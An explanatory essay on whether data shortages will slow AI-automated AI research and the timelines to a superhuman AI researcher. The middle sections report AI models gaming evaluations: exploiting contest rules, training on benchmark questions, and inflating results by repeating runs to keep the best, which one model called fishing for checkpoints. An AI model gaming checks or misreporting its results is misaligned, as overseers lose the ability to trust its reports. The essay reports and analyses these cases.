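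The handicap with new techniques may well grow for a time. The first major technique that AI invents will still build mostly on methods people have written about. Later ones may build mostly on AI's own inventions, so human writing will help less with each. Once human writing hardly helps at all, the handicap can't grow further from this cause. The handicap could also shrink, since AI companies would be trying to develop methods that learn from fewer examples.

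Davidson also describes a case in which data problems speed up the acceleration. If improving data gets steadily harder as it approaches the level of the best experts, this has already slowed progress a little each year. Forecasts based on past progress include that slowdown, so progress would be faster than forecast once AI is past that level. Davidson thinks a single slowdown is more likely, but notes that if progress has not slowed in areas where data are already close to expert level, the effect must be small. Formal mathematics fits this description, since AI has gone on to prove theorems that no person had proved. However, Lean made it unusually easy to construct good data there, so other fields may be harder.

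Epoch AI tested how fast models learn from experience by having them repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they learned from earlier games. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 have since become the first models to improve substantially over ten games. One game is a narrow test, but if the improvement carries over to research, models could learn new techniques more easily than Davidson assumes.

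Davidson is more concerned that some algorithmic advances work better when developers train models with more computing power and data. If progress would be only half as fast with training compute held constant, r would also be half as large. A value of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and progress would slow instead of accelerating. Davidson classes this as a shortage of computing power, not data. The distinction matters less where models generate their own data, because fixed computing power also limits how many checked attempts a laboratory can make.

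### Which parts of AI research have a checker

AI research is a mixture of tasks, and only some of them give a model a quick and reliable verdict:

| Task | What can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster without changing its output | Tests and a timer | Cases the tests leave out |
| Training a network to a given accuracy in less time | A timer and held-out examples | Lucky runs and ways around the rules |
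| Finding a new training method | Benchmark scores | Whether the method is new or works elsewhere |
| Choosing which question to study | Results, often much later | Whether another question would have been better |
| Running a laboratory for years | Its long-term record | Which decisions made the difference |

Even the most checkable of these tasks have no checker as reliable as Lean's kernel. In one contest, models try to shorten the training of a small image-recognition network. The same code gives different results each time, so *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, scored each solution by running it 200 times. Anthropic's Fable set a record but also exploited the rules. The earlier models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly small improvements, such as cutting the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

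Agents also cheat when the goal is a benchmark score. *ImportAI 449* describes a test in which agents had to improve small language models by further training. Some trained the models on the benchmark's own questions. The best agent, using Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the models before this training and 51.1% for versions trained by human teams.

A score also does little to reward original ideas. Prime Intellect, a company that ran a similar research contest without internet access, found that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Newer models did differ greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. All the models had the same feedback, so a lack of feedback can't explain these differences, but their earlier training data might.

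### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks a lack of data will slow an intelligence explosion much more than Davidson expects. Reed told Transformer that AI needs such data to master the research process in the first place. That process includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and judging which ideas are worth pursuing ("research taste"). Much of the relevant knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that no one has run.

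A more efficient learning algorithm doesn't solve this problem, because it still needs something to learn from. Companies could record the missing data, but Reed expects that to be slow. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, AI companies would first need months of recordings. Their first attempt would probably fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this kind of data. Reed expects many such delays to add several years to the process.

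Davidson answers that AI companies have an advantage in automating their own work. They can watch their models fail at real research tasks, and their human researchers can write examples and tests to correct the failures. This argument seems convincing for tasks that give results within hours or days, such as debugging an experiment. It is weaker for choosing a research programme, where each example may take months and researchers may still disagree about why it succeeded.

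The two disagree less about the period before AI can do most AI research. Davidson accepts that data problems could significantly delay automation at that stage, because there is plenty of data on coding but far less on research taste. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to build training data for most parts of the research process.

Much of that data comes from training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and receive a score. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds these environments for several leading AI companies. He says a shortage of experts severely limits production. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. To write realistic attacks, the company needs skilled red-teamers, who look for weaknesses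 in a system by attacking it, and their supply is limited. McIntyre warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

Experts matter so much here because they usually have to write scoring rules for each new kind of task when they build a training environment, whereas Lean's developers wrote one checker that works for every theorem. A model trained with weak rules learns to exploit them, as happened with Tan's rules in software verification. Generating more problems is therefore not enough, because someone also has to decide what counts as a good answer.

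Companies are spending heavily to overcome this. Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and that some people guess they use about 20% of their computing power to generate data. Forethought reports that Mercor, a marketplace for expert labour, had gross revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026. That figure overstates how much expert work goes into the most advanced models, since it includes Mercor's margins and other kinds of work. McIntyre's argument suggests that more spending would not quickly produce more experts. AI could help by writing the scoring rules itself, and McIntyre accepts that the limits on current methods could eventually change.

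### Tests of automated AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI asked two models to carry out a whole research project instead of a single task. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors to invent a better way to train a language model. It then compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

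OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a method that achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But the method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar training times. Anthropic's Fable 5 found no method that improved performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best ones. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This works because training is partly random. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. A prover can't do the same in Lean, because Lean rejects a false proof however often it is submitted. A research loop that trained on its own reported successes would need a much more careful filter.

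Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the paper. One paper was evidently not enough for the models to master the technique, as we would expect from Davidson's argument about new techniques. But the models may simply have been bad at running experiments, and the test covers only one method developed by humans.

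There is stronger evidence that AI speeds up research when people direct it. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

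The main evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but calls this substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

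Others dispute AI's share. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

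Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A shortage of human-written text has evidently not stopped progress at Anthropic from speeding up. But AI companies were also buying and generating more data during this period, so we can't infer from this finding what would have happened with a fixed supply. Lorica (2026) also points out, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A data shortage should matter least on those tasks.

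The results from Epoch and METR are compatible because AI can make researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments, while people still choose the questions and catch misleading results. Davidson roughly estimates that overall AI progress would double in speed once a company's AIs could do as much research without its people as its people could without recent AI. METR's estimate suggests that a company can get much of that speed-up before its AI can reliably do research alone.

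### Whether skill at checked tasks carries over

If training on mathematics and code also improved research judgement, companies would need much less data about judgement. There is some evidence that training transfers between subjects whose answers can be checked. In the *CompassPlay* experiments, a coding model that trained on its own programming problems also got better at mathematics. This is weaker evidence of transfer to research judgement, because mathematical answers are also easy to check and the reference set for the best result contained mathematics problems.

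In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment with artificial word problems, skills carried over to a second kind of story only if the earlier training data included enough examples of that kind. By analogy, a model may need some examples of research judgement before practice at mathematics can improve its judgement. Neither experiment measured a skill that lacks a checker, and Forethought describes the generalisation of reinforcement learning as still "fairly limited".

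Davidson's forecast relies on a different kind of transfer, in which the learning algorithm carries over to new tasks. A network trained on chess can't play Go well, but AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm to master both games. Similarly, AI could develop a more efficient learning algorithm on mathematics and code, test it on very different digital tasks, and then use it to learn other jobs from scratch. Davidson also cites human learning, which evolution shaped for survival on the savannah and people now use for string theory.

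Learning algorithms do seem to transfer much better than trained networks. But even an algorithm that learns quickly needs feedback, and AlphaZero's examples are less reassuring about its availability, because chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear winner. Transformer notes that AlphaZero learned chess in four hours, while self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because safety limits how quickly developers can test each new version.

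Davidson thinks people could quickly supply the missing experience for ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. That might be plenty for common office tasks. It would help less with decisions whose consequences take years to appear, because four months of recordings would include many such decisions but few of their results.

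### How the AI Futures Project's forecast treats data

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even with its most aggressive settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

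None of the methods in the update's summary has a separate term for data. Some extrapolate recent progress, how much AI speeds up employees' work, or the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Another keeps only the runs of the group's forecasting model that match METR's estimates. But data can still affect the forecasts indirectly. If more training environments helped produce the recent trend, extending it assumes that companies will keep finding enough experts to build them, or that AI will take over the work.

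The forecasting model also measures progress partly in effective compute (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If much of what looks like algorithmic progress has come from better data, as Davidson thinks plausible, a shortage of good data would slow the growth of effective compute. The forecast would then be wrong about future growth even if it had measured past growth correctly.

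One of the update's main methods extrapolates research taste and predicts a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Reed thinks taste is one of the skills that lack data, and METR's evidence of acceleration comes mostly from well-specified tasks. If taste improves more slowly than performance on those tasks, the forecast date is too early.

Another of the methods, a simple model by Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress alone can sustain the acceleration. Davidson would not be surprised if data problems made it take up to twice as long, or about two years. Reed expects a much larger delay of several years. Some of that delay could come before AI can do research without people, which would also push back the 2027 date.
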